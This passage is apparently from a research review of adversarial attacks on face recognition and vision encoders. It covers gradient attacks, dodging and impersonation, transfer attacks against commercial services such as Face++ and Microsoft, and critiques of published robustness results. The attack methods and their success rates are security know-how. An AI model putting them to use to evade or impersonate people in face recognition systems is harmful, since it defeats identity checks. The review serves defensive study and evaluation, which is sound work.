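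The two studies used very different attacks. Rozsa and colleagues computed one gradient per image and searched along that line, either away from the correct class or towards the most similar wrong one. Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at each step and aimed at a random class. A straight-line search overstates the change needed where the gradient changes direction quickly. If it does so faster in a deep ResNet than in AlexNet, the ResNet will appear more robust than it is. In Su and colleagues' tests on these networks, the single-step attack FGSM reached a random target less than 3% of the time, while the iterative version nearly always did.

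The choice of images may also matter. Rozsa and colleagues attacked 10,000 training images that all eight networks classified correctly. The more accurate networks have probably fitted those images more closely, which would give the correct class a larger lead over the others. Su and colleagues used validation images, and found the same trend on the 327 that all 18 models got right.

Su and colleagues have the better evidence in terms of attack strength, but their measurements have other problems. They let the image size vary between networks, whereas Rozsa and colleagues gave every network images 224 pixels on a side, retraining AlexNet slightly to do so. The standard large NASNet takes images 331 pixels on a side, and AlexNet takes images 227 pixels on a side. By the square-root rule, that alone would make NASNet about 1.5 times easier to fool, which is part of the 3.4-fold difference on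 the fitted line. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Su and colleagues divide the $\ell_2$ norm by the number of pixels. The norm of a uniform change grows only with the square root of that number, so larger images get lower robustness scores for the same change per pixel.

Su and colleagues fitted the line only to the six models on the Pareto frontier, which are roughly those that no other model beats on both accuracy and robustness. Such a frontier slopes downwards by definition. A trade-off across all models would not predict that one of the MobileNets, which is right on only 59.1% of images, is also among the easiest to fool. The line also cannot extend much further, since it reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%. The results support a narrower finding, that the most accurate of these 18 models was not the most robust.

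The two ImageNet studies partly agree about networks within the same family. Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and generally more accurate than shallower versions. This relationship between accuracy and robustness reverses in comparisons across families, especially with AlexNet.

Face models do not follow the ImageNet line. Error rates on LFW differ by up to sixfold across Yang and colleagues' 15 undefended networks, compared with 2.5-fold between AlexNet and NASNet. At 5 levels per halving of the error rate, the most and least accurate face models would differ by about 13 levels, but no two of the networks compared earlier differ by much more than half a level under the same attack.

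There is a hint of the opposite pattern, in which more accurate networks are more robust. Seven of the networks share a training set and, according to the benchmark's revised model list, the CosFace loss. The revised list settles the earlier doubt about their labels. Dodging took 1.6 to 1.8 levels against the two with 99.7% accuracy, 1.3 to 1.4 against the two with 99.5%, and about 1.2 against the three with 99.2% to 99.4%. However, these accuracies differ by a few dozen pairs at most, and the two most accurate networks are also by far the largest. Size or design could explain both the accuracy and the robustness, and the same may be true of the ImageNet families.

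## General-purpose encoders used for specialised tasks

The studies so far compare specialised and generic models as separate networks, but in many current systems they are two stages of one model. A developer takes a large encoder (a network that outputs an embedding) that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, and adapts it to a narrow task. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists biometric verification and medical image analysis among the security-sensitive uses of such encoders. Kilany and Mahfouz describe face verification systems that increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text together.

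Self-supervised pretraining trains an encoder on unlabelled images, for example by teaching it to produce similar embeddings for two different crops of the same photograph. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder further on a smaller set of images for a specific task. Experimenters can measure the model's robustness before, during and after fine-tuning.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tests a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures in 21,843 classes and then adapted to five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects), CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). At intervals during fine-tuning, the researchers attacked the test images with 15 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most one level.

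The comparison covers seven methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a new classification layer. The other five train at most 4% of the network's parameters. BitFit changes only the bias terms, LoRA adds small matrices to the attention layers, Adapter and Compacter insert small modules between layers, and (IA)³ rescales intermediate values.

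On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues report a similar rise and fall for every method. The rise is expected because a new class layer starts at chance accuracy, and a model that misclassifies an image can't classify it correctly under attack. This doesn't explain the fall, which happened while clean accuracy was still improving.

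Their explanation is that the model first reuses features from pretraining, then learns features of the new images that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to alter. They support this with a linear model that has $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. Pretraining gives every feature a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. They derive that 99% accuracy requires

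$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so full fine-tuning, with $k = d$, would let the model rely on weaker features. But the derivation treats the $k$ updated features as new, independent ones. With $k = d$, fine-tuning only doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the output, so the requirement stays at $2.33/\sqrt{d}$. The explanation may still be right, but this model doesn't support it.

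To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack throughout training. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | Adapter | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
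| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| CUB-200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The paper concludes that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. BitFit is clearly ahead on the two CIFAR datasets, but Compacter leads it by only 0.01 on each of the other three, a difference too small to be meaningful without repeated runs. The paper also reports that Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256 and 24% above it on Stanford Dogs, but according to the table, these two figures are swapped.

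The target task also affected the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable as accuracy approached its maximum, while on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs it fell sharply over the last ten points of accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to task complexity, since telling bird species apart requires finer details than telling a bird from a truck. Face recognition also has to separate many variants of one kind of thing, so it might behave like the bird and dog datasets, but they did not test faces. The areas don't consistently follow task complexity, since Caltech-256 has the largest area with every method and CIFAR-100 does about as badly as Stanford Dogs.

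Freezing the encoder did not preserve robustness. Linear probing leaves the generic features unchanged, yet its area is smaller than that of full fine-tuning on all five datasets. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the gap, but the result is evidence against the idea that a generic encoder is robust and loses that robustness when it is specialised.

### Self-supervised and supervised encoders

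*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. It concludes that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet, and also on other classification tasks when the encoder is frozen. The advantage shrinks in object detection and segmentation.

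The conclusion is based on averages over 34 attacks, many of which are not strong white-box attacks. One alters a single pixel and barely lowers accuracy. Sixteen are universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to every image. Overall, the supervised network lost 55% of its accuracy on average, and the self-supervised networks lost 46% to 57%.

The white-box results are less favourable. The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD on ImageNet, and under FGSM on CIFAR-10 with the encoder first frozen and then fine-tuned. Çağatan and colleagues give the attack budgets without a unit, but the budgets are almost certainly in pixel levels. The FGSM budget is 0.25.

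| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | PGD, 0.25 | PGD, 1 | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 35.3 | 0.4 | 42.8 | 62.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 42.4 | 1.5 | 33.0 | 66.9 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 39.6 | 0.7 | 31.0 | 67.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 25.7 | 0.2 | 27.6 | 77.8 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 42.4 | 1.1 | 33.0 | 72.0 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 0.3 | 37.9 | 67.3 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
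| VICReg | 71.3 | 42.4 | 1.5 | 33.0 | 68.6 |

At a budget of one level, PGD left every encoder with an accuracy of 1.5% or less. At a quarter of a level, four self-supervised encoders were more accurate than the supervised one and three were less accurate. These figures are probably too high. Single-step FGSM lowered the accuracy of DINO, SimCLR and SwAV slightly more than 20 steps of PGD did, and 40 steps of PGD lowered accuracy slightly less than 20 steps did for all eight encoders. The step size was probably too large for so small a budget.

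With frozen encoders, the supervised network is the most robust of the eight on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it is the least robust, and SwAV goes from least robust to most robust. Çağatan and colleagues likewise found almost no rank correlation (0.12) between how much accuracy encoders lost to per-image attacks on ImageNet and how much they lost after fine-tuning, compared with 0.79 when the encoders stayed frozen. An encoder's robustness is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of a specialised model fine-tuned from it. However, the CIFAR figures come from FGSM alone, and a stronger attack might shrink the apparent gains from fine-tuning.

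Robustness also varies widely among self-supervised models. Three successive versions of MoCo kept 17.9%, 24.0% and 42.4% accuracy under PGD at a quarter of a level. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer of similar size raised DINO's accuracy under this attack from 25.7% to 51.0% but lowered MoCoV3's from 42.4% to 33.4%.

Çağatan and colleagues also measured how far FGSM turned the logits $l$ compared with the encoder's features $f$:

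$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(l,\,l_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(f,\,f_{\text{adv}})\big)}$$

On ImageNet, $D$ ranged from 0.7 to 1.4, so the features turned about as much as the logits. This fits the prediction that the weakness is in the shared layers.

The supervised result also improves the comparison between face models and object classifiers under untargeted attack, which earlier relied on a single image. PGD at a quarter of a level made the supervised ResNet-50 misclassify more than half of the images it had classified correctly, so its median minimum perturbation is below 0.25 levels. Dodging took 1.4 to 1.8 levels against the 50-layer face networks of Yang and colleagues, which is at least about six times as much. The larger ImageNet images should account for a factor of about two, and ImageNet's many similar classes probably account for much of the rest. Even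 so, face models look less fragile than an ImageNet classifier under an untargeted attack, whereas they looked more fragile under a targeted one. The medical networks no longer stand out under PGD, because a one-level attack also leaves the ImageNet ResNet-50 with almost no accuracy.

### Attacks on an encoder's embedding

When many applications share one public encoder, an attacker can target the encoder without knowing the application. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested such an attack on DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer trained on 142 million images, and on several other encoders. It uses PGD to solve

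$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding of a set of training images. Subtracting it matters because some encoders' embeddings all point in roughly the same direction.

This is close to a dodging attack on a face model, since lowering the cosine between two unit-length embeddings raises their squared distance. But Pulfer and colleagues use the original image as the reference, not a second photograph, and push the embedding as far as the budget allows because there is no threshold to cross. They also describe a targeted version that moves the embedding towards a chosen point, as impersonation does, but they tested only the untargeted one.

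The algorithm printed in their paper starts from the unaltered image, where the gradient of the cosine similarity is zero. FaceQAN avoids this problem by adding noise. The attack clearly worked, so rounding errors or a detail of the code must have made the first change to the image.

A vision transformer computes one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 model when the root mean square change to the image is about 2.6 pixel levels. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones.

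| What the attack changes | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Whole-image vector | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Classifier's output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

An attack on the patch vectors harms performance on each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task. The same approach cut the accuracy of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, from 56.0% to 0.03% on ImageNet-style pictures, which CLIP classified without task-specific training. It also worked against PaliGemma, a vision-language model, although the attack used only the model's image encoder. PaliGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images fell from 95.9% to 76.0%, and its main captioning score fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

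Image retrieval is the closest of these tasks to face identification, because both compare a query's embedding with stored ones. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2 with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of three levels. Mean average precision in retrieval fell from 84.5 to 0.5, and classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to zero. Undefended face models also fail within three levels on most pairs, so this budget is too large to show which kind of encoder is more fragile.

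Belousov and colleagues proposed rounding each colour value to one of a few levels and spreading the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. Using three levels and then blurring the image gave 89.0% classification accuracy under PGD, compared with 88.6% for the blur alone. The combination had a larger advantage against SIA, an attack designed to survive image processing, with 79.6% accuracy compared with 69.7% for the blur alone. They also tested attacks that approximated the gradient of the rounding step, but as described, these did not account for the blur, which is easy to differentiate. The combined defence still needs testing against attacks that account for both steps.

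Attacks computed on a public encoder can also work on specialised models fine-tuned from it. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 and two other encoders on ImageNet, then tested the fine-tuned copies with embedding attacks computed on the public originals. Copies adapted with LoRA kept 10% to 16% accuracy, while fully fine-tuned copies kept 85% to 92%. Full fine-tuning therefore protects against an attacker who has only the original encoder, but not necessarily against one who has the fine-tuned weights.

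### A general-purpose encoder among face matchers

The University of Notre Dame's camera-interference study, *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (July 2026), is the most direct recent test of a general-purpose encoder on faces. It compares seven face matchers, including the general-purpose encoder DINOv3. The table gives each matcher's false non-match rates, the percentage of same-person comparisons it wrongly rejected, in pairs, with the figure for clean images first and the figure for images with interference second.

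| Matcher | Training loss | At a false accept rate of 0.1% | At a false accept rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | Softmax, then triplet | 5.2 / 7.6 | 3.9 / 6.4 |
| SFace | Hypersphere loss | 6.1 / 8.1 | 6.1 / 7.3 |
| GhostFaceNet | ArcFace | 6.0 / 8.4 | 6.2 / 7.1 |
| buffalo_l | ArcFace | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| antelopev2 | ArcFace | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| VeriLook | Not public | 0.0 / 22.0 | Not tested |
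| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 0.7 / 100.0 | 0.03 / 73.2 |

DINOv3 had by far the most false non-matches, while two ArcFace-trained models, buffalo_l and antelopev2, had none. The paper recommends ArcFace as the best defence, but the models also differ in training data and backbone, so the test does not isolate the effect of the ArcFace loss. GhostFaceNet was also trained with ArcFace, yet its error rate rose about as much as those of VGG-Face and SFace.

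The effect on GhostFaceNet, VGG-Face and SFace was small. At a false accept rate of 1%, GhostFaceNet's error rate even fell with interference, from 7.6% to 7.1%. In the paper, an attack on a person counts as successful if that person's error rate rises at all. By this measure, the interference succeeded on 52% to 58% of people against these three models, not much more than chance variation might produce. The 96% evasion rate against VGG-Face, at a false accept rate of 5%, is hard to interpret without a figure for clean images, because with 50 people in the test, a clean photograph would match two or three wrong people on average at that rate.

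The large effect on DINOv3 is much less likely to be noise, but it may come partly from the threshold. A general-purpose encoder has learned to separate faces from cars and trees, so it probably places all faces fairly close together. Keeping false matches down would then require a strict threshold, and a modest shift in the embedding would cause a rejection. The drop in false non-matches from 100% to 73.2% at the looser threshold fits this explanation. The strictest threshold is also imprecise, because the study set it from only 1,225 different-person pairs, and a false-match rate of 0.1% allows only about one of them to match.

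Nobody optimised the interference against any of the models. Under gradient attacks, ArcFace-trained models were about as fragile as other face models. DINOv3's false non-matches suggest that an attacker could easily evade recognition at a strict threshold, but the same threshold could make impersonation harder.

No published study appears to have run white-box attacks on a face-specific model and a CLIP or DINO encoder using the same face pairs. Kilany and Mahfouz cover several attacks in their discussion of vision-language models, but no such comparison. The experiment would need to set both models to the same false accept rate and measure the minimum perturbations for dodging and impersonation separately. Repeating the attacks at intervals while fine-tuning the general-purpose encoder on faces, as Li and colleagues did with other images, would show how those perturbations change as it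 becomes a face model.

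## Attacks carried from one model to another, and tests of commercial services

When an adversarial example computed on one model (the source) also fools another (the target), the two models share a weakness. The attacker used only the source's gradient to choose the change, but the change also pushes the target's output towards a wrong answer.

The first-order theory shows how little two models need to have in common for this to happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's embedding distance and $h$ the gradient of the source's. An FGSM step computed on the source changes the target's distance by about $\epsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)$, while a step computed on the target itself changes it by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. If the signs of the two gradients agree on a share $q$ of the target's total sensitivity, the ratio of the two effects is

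$$\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)}{\lVert g\rVert_1} = 2q - 1$$

For unrelated models, $q$ is one half and the ratio is zero. In the RobFR benchmark, the median impersonation attack on the 50-layer ArcFace network needed a change of 1.25 levels with white-box access, while the transfer tests allowed changes of up to 8 levels. A transferred attack could therefore succeed with about 16% of the white-box effect, which requires the signs to agree on only 58% of the sensitivity. This estimate is rough for changes of this size.

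A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the target may be robust, the source model may have been a poor choice, or the two systems may crop the face differently.

### Transfer among face models

Yang and colleagues computed attacks on each of their 15 undefended models and tested them on the other 14, using 100 steps and a budget of 8 levels. Attacks transferred well between models of the same architecture family, and among the models trained with AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace. Yang and colleagues attribute the second result to the additive angular margin in all three losses. Attacks computed on FaceNet, which the benchmark lists as trained with triplet loss, transferred worst. Lightweight networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to attack.

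These comparisons mix the effects of loss and architecture. The additive-margin networks have the same or nearly the same backbone, while FaceNet differs from most of the other models in both respects. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) separated the two by training a ResNet-50 on CASIA-WebFace with four losses. They set every threshold at a false accept rate of 0.001, then tried to impersonate 100 people from photographs of 100 others (10,000 pairs), with a budget of 10 levels. The table gives success rates in per cent for a basic iterative attack on the embedding.

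| Source | Softmax target | Triplet target | CosFace target | ArcFace target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 9.9 | 20.7 | 24.4 |
| Triplet | 27.2 | – | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| CosFace | 11.8 | 14.1 | – | 31.6 |
| ArcFace | 6.4 | 7.9 | 16.9 | – |

When the source networks share the same backbone, attacks made on the one trained with triplet loss transfer best to every target. The poor transfer of attacks from FaceNet in RobFR is therefore probably due to its architecture or some other difference rather than triplet loss.

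Attacks may instead transfer among margin-trained models because these models are easier to impersonate, whether or not the source also has a margin. In the table, CosFace and ArcFace are the easiest targets for every source, including the triplet network, whose examples fool ArcFace about twice as often as examples from CosFace do. RobFR's white-box results also support this explanation, although its thresholds had different false accept rates, a problem that Zhong and Deng avoided.

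They also varied the architecture and the training photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on CASIA-WebFace with softmax appears in all three experiments, so it can serve as a reference. The table shows how often attacks transferred from it and to it when the other network differed in one respect.

| What differs | From the reference network | To the reference network |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 5–11% | 31–66% |
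| Loss | 10–24% | 6–27% |
| Architecture | 12–40% | 13–52% |

The highest transfer rates between architectures, 40% and 52%, were for SENet-50, which is built from the same kind of block as the reference network. Rates for every other pair in the experiment were between 4% and 19%. This supports the finding that related architectures share weaknesses.

The effect of the training photographs depends on the direction of the attack. Examples computed on the network trained on VGGFace2 fooled the reference network 66% of the time, but only 7% of attacks in the opposite direction succeeded. What the two models have in common can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The quality of the source model evidently matters a great deal, and the resistance of the target model may matter too. Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker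 more than knowing its training data. Here, that is true on average of attacks on the reference network, but not of attacks computed on it.

Attacks computed on an Inception-ResNet fooled MobileNet 9% of the time and the two larger networks 18% to 19% of the time, so the experiment does not support the claim that lightweight networks are easy targets. RobFR's lightweight models had loose thresholds, which would have made impersonation, but not dodging, easier.

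### Whether transfer is harder for faces

Yang and colleagues suggest why attacks might transfer less easily between face models than between object classifiers. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output, and found that different face models rely on different parts of the same face. They write that ordinary image classifiers generally rely on similar regions, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves.

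Landmark-guided cutout, an attack based on this idea, hides small squares around facial landmarks such as the eyes and nose while it computes the change to the image. This keeps the attack from depending too much on any one region. It transferred better than FGSM, BIM and the momentum method, and better than hiding a random square of the same total area, which supports the idea that the regions matter.

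But attacks also transfer better when the attacker varies something unrelated to facial regions. Zhong and Deng randomly disabled parts of the source network at each step to keep the attack from fitting one network too closely. The success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet rose from 12% to 54%. When they combined this method with momentum and random changes to the image, every success rate in the loss experiment rose to at least 82%. Much of the apparent difficulty of transfer was therefore due to the weakness of the basic attack.

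Differences between Grad-CAM maps also do not necessarily reflect differences between models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) got noticeably different maps from a single ArcFace model when they cropped the same photograph differently.

The measured rates don't suggest that transfer is harder for faces. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues' attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 22.8% of the time with BIM and 48.8% with momentum. Between the related face networks ResNet-50 and SENet-50, the basic attack succeeded 40% to 52% of the time, and 65% to 77% with momentum. The face attacks had to produce a match with a chosen person, whereas the ImageNet attacks only had to produce a wrong label. The results don't establish that transfer is easier for faces either, because the budgets and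 the degree of relatedness between the models differ.

Impersonation attacks may transfer well because they work on embeddings. Zhong and Deng also tried targeted attacks on the source model's class scores, aiming for the training identity that the model assigned to the target person. Attacks on the embedding transferred about two to eight times as often. Zhong and Deng suggest that face models resemble each other more in their embedding spaces than in their class outputs. However, the comparison favours embedding attacks because it measures success by embedding distance.

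### Transfer between tasks

Transferring attacks between a face model and a model trained for another task would show more directly whether specialisation removes a shared weakness. *Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition* (2022) tested whether adversarial images computed on a gender classifier also fool a face recognition network with the same kind of architecture and input, using networks based on VGG16 and ResNet-50.

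FGSM examples transferred when both photographs in a comparison had perturbations of the same size. A second attack, based on a pixel-guided denoiser, did not transfer. According to the study, this lack of transfer could be useful, because a person could alter a photograph to hide their gender from a classifier while remaining recognisable.

The FGSM result suggests that training for a different task does not remove every shared weakness. However, the attack transferred when both photographs in a comparison were altered, whereas an attacker normally alters one and leaves the stored photograph unchanged. Zhong and Deng found that adding the same perturbation to two photographs can make a face model rate them as similar, and they excluded such pairs from one of their tests. A similar effect could have contributed here, although perturbations of equal size need not be identical.

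The denoiser result is weak evidence that the models have separate weaknesses, because a different attack might have transferred. Pulfer and colleagues' attacks on fine-tuned encoders also had mixed results, with transfer depending on the fine-tuning method.

### Face detection and cropping

An attack computed on one crop of a face may weaken when the target system crops the photograph differently. To isolate this effect, Croft and colleagues used the same ArcFace model for the attack and the test and changed only the face detector or the resizing method. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks, including the momentum method at a budget of 8 levels, and tested seven detectors.

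Nearly every attack succeeded when it used the same face detector as the recognition system. Mismatched detectors lowered the success rate by as much as 78 percentage points. That largest fall was for LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs on social media, which succeeded only 22% of the time when it used the CenterFace detector and the recognition system used OpenCV's. Most mismatches lowered success much less. Among MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace, which crop faces in similar ways, success stayed at 98% or higher.

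The 78-point fall probably reflects the threshold as well as the crop. Photographs altered with LowKey and CenterFace had an average cosine similarity to other photographs of the same person of 0.36 in the OpenCV system and 0.41 in a system with the Dlib detector. The attack succeeded 80% of the time in the Dlib system, even though the altered faces were a better match there. Croft and colleagues set each system's threshold separately, at a false accept rate of 5%, and the OpenCV system's threshold must have been much looser.

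The resizing method had little effect, except on the momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing. That attack barely moved the embedding even when the recognition system resized images in the same way, so the attack itself seems to have failed.

An attack loses some strength even when the attacker knows the detector, because the perturbation slightly shifts the region that the detector selects. When the detector was run again on the altered photographs, the average similarity between an original photograph and its LowKey version rose from −0.58 to −0.30. White-box tests on fixed crops, such as those in RobFR, may therefore overstate how well the same images would work against a complete system.

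A mismatch in cropping is not a dependable defence, because an attacker can recover much of the loss it causes by optimising over several detectors and resizing methods at once. Against the OpenCV system, this raised LowKey's success rate to 90%, from 66% for the original attack with MTCNN.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) studies perturbations that people add to their own photographs for privacy. It finds that realistic preprocessing weakens this protection more on newer models. For the momentum method, preprocessing removed 56% of the protection measured in the usual laboratory set-up on four models from 2016 to 2019, and 90% to 98% on three modern ones. Attacks that took the preprocessing into account did better on all three modern models, by 38 to 56 percentage points for the momentum method.

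### Commercial services

Commercial services are the hardest case for a transfer attack because the attacker knows neither the model nor its preprocessing. Yang and colleagues tested services from Microsoft and Tencent for the RobFR benchmark, which they last revised in 2021. They computed adversarial examples with landmark-guided cutout on the public ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace models, and set each service's threshold to the value that worked best on clean LFW pairs.

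Dodging attacks succeeded against Microsoft's service 76.7% of the time, and impersonation attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time. Tencent's service was more resistant, but Yang and colleagues still judged it unreliable for security uses. Accuracy on clean images, which was 98.8% for Microsoft and 99.5% for Tencent, was little guide to these weaknesses.

Zhong and Deng tested four commercial services in 2020. They altered 4,069 LFW photographs, chosen to affect as many of the benchmark's 6,000 pairs as possible with few images, and published them as a test set called TALFW. They sent each pair to a service only once and did not use the answers to improve the attack. The table gives verification accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

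| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.5 | 69.3 |
| Microsoft | 98.1 | 70.9 |
| Baidu | 97.7 | 72.1 |
| Face++ | 97.0 | 73.9 |
| All four services combined | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| Public ArcFace, 100 layers | 99.8 | 63.5 |
| Public ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.4 | 50.8 |

Combining the four services gave the highest accuracy of any commercial option on clean photographs, but on the altered ones it did no better than Face++ alone. If the services had failed on different pairs, combining them should have corrected many of the errors, so they evidently share weaknesses with one another as well as with the models that Zhong and Deng used to compute the changes.

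In a separate impersonation test on Face++, the best attack succeeded 88.4% of the time at the service's threshold for a false accept rate of one in a thousand, and 73.7% at its threshold for one in a hundred thousand. The stricter threshold lowered the success rate, as expected from the geometry, but most attacks still succeeded.

TALFW also allows a rough comparison of defences. An undefended 50-layer ArcFace network scored 54.2% on it. JPEG compression raised this to 73.9%, Gaussian blur to 78.0% and adversarial training to 82.2%, while accuracy on clean LFW pairs stayed above 99.5% in each case. The gain from blur makes it more plausible that blurring helped the winning team in the 2025 face recognition challenge. But the altered images were fixed in advance, so these figures don't apply to an attacker who plans for the defence.

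The models behind these services have probably changed since 2020, and there is less recent evidence. *Flux-Guard* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit faces so that they resemble another person. It reports consistently high match scores from Face++ and the Chinese service Aliyun. An average match score doesn't show how many images would pass a given threshold. Edits made by an image generator can also change pixels by more than pixel-perturbation attacks allow.

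*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tested Face++ and a second commercial service. Attacks that accounted for preprocessing outperformed the standard versions on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points, so at least one current service remains open to transferred attacks. Face++ also accepted 1.7% of 300 unaltered pairs of different people (uncertainty range 0.5% to 3.8%) at its documented threshold for a 0.1% false accept rate. If this holds for other photographs, studies that rely on the documented threshold test a more lenient system than intended, and some of their successful impersonations would have matched without an attack.

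Commercial object recognition is vulnerable too. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) computed adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tried them on a Baidu service that recognises more than 100,000 categories. Its new attack fooled the service at least 5% more often than earlier attacks, whether success meant a wrong top answer or no correct answer among the top five. The test used only 60 images, and with so many categories a wrong top answer may be closely related to the right one. The test also does not show whether face services are more or less vulnerable than generic ones.

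### A ready-made test suite

A customer who can't see a system's weights can't run a white-box attack, but can use transfer to test the system on a fixed set of altered photographs. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents such a set, called RobFace, with 26,336 samples in eight groups. Two groups contain pixel perturbations limited by the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, and the other six contain visible changes such as glasses, masks and lighting.

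Researchers built a set of test images for measuring the robustness of face recognition systems. They generated many candidate images on one ArcFace-trained network, ranging from nearly harmless to strongly adversarial. They then measured the robustness of five face systems with the PGD attack, and an optimiser chose the candidates on which the systems' scores best matched the PGD results. Testing a new system on these images takes about 0.3% of the time that PGD needs.

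Across all the systems, the correlation between RobFace scores and white-box PGD results was 0.92 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and 0.97 for $\ell_2$. Over the eight groups, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. These figures include the five systems used to choose the images, for which a close match is expected. For the three systems not used to choose the images, the average correlation was 0.95, but with only three points a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

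The agreement is promising but needs testing on many more systems. In the lighting group, RobFace ranked the systems correctly but gave noticeably different scores from PGD, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores agree. Because all the candidate images come from one network, systems with a related architecture might also score worse than their white-box robustness would justify.

A developer could also train a system on the published images. When Zhang and Sun did this, one system's score on the glasses test rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored 0.52 on a new selection of images. They attribute the remaining gain to real robustness, since training on the suite is a form of adversarial training, though the new images came from the same pool of candidates. A PGD attack on the retrained system would show how much of the gain is real.
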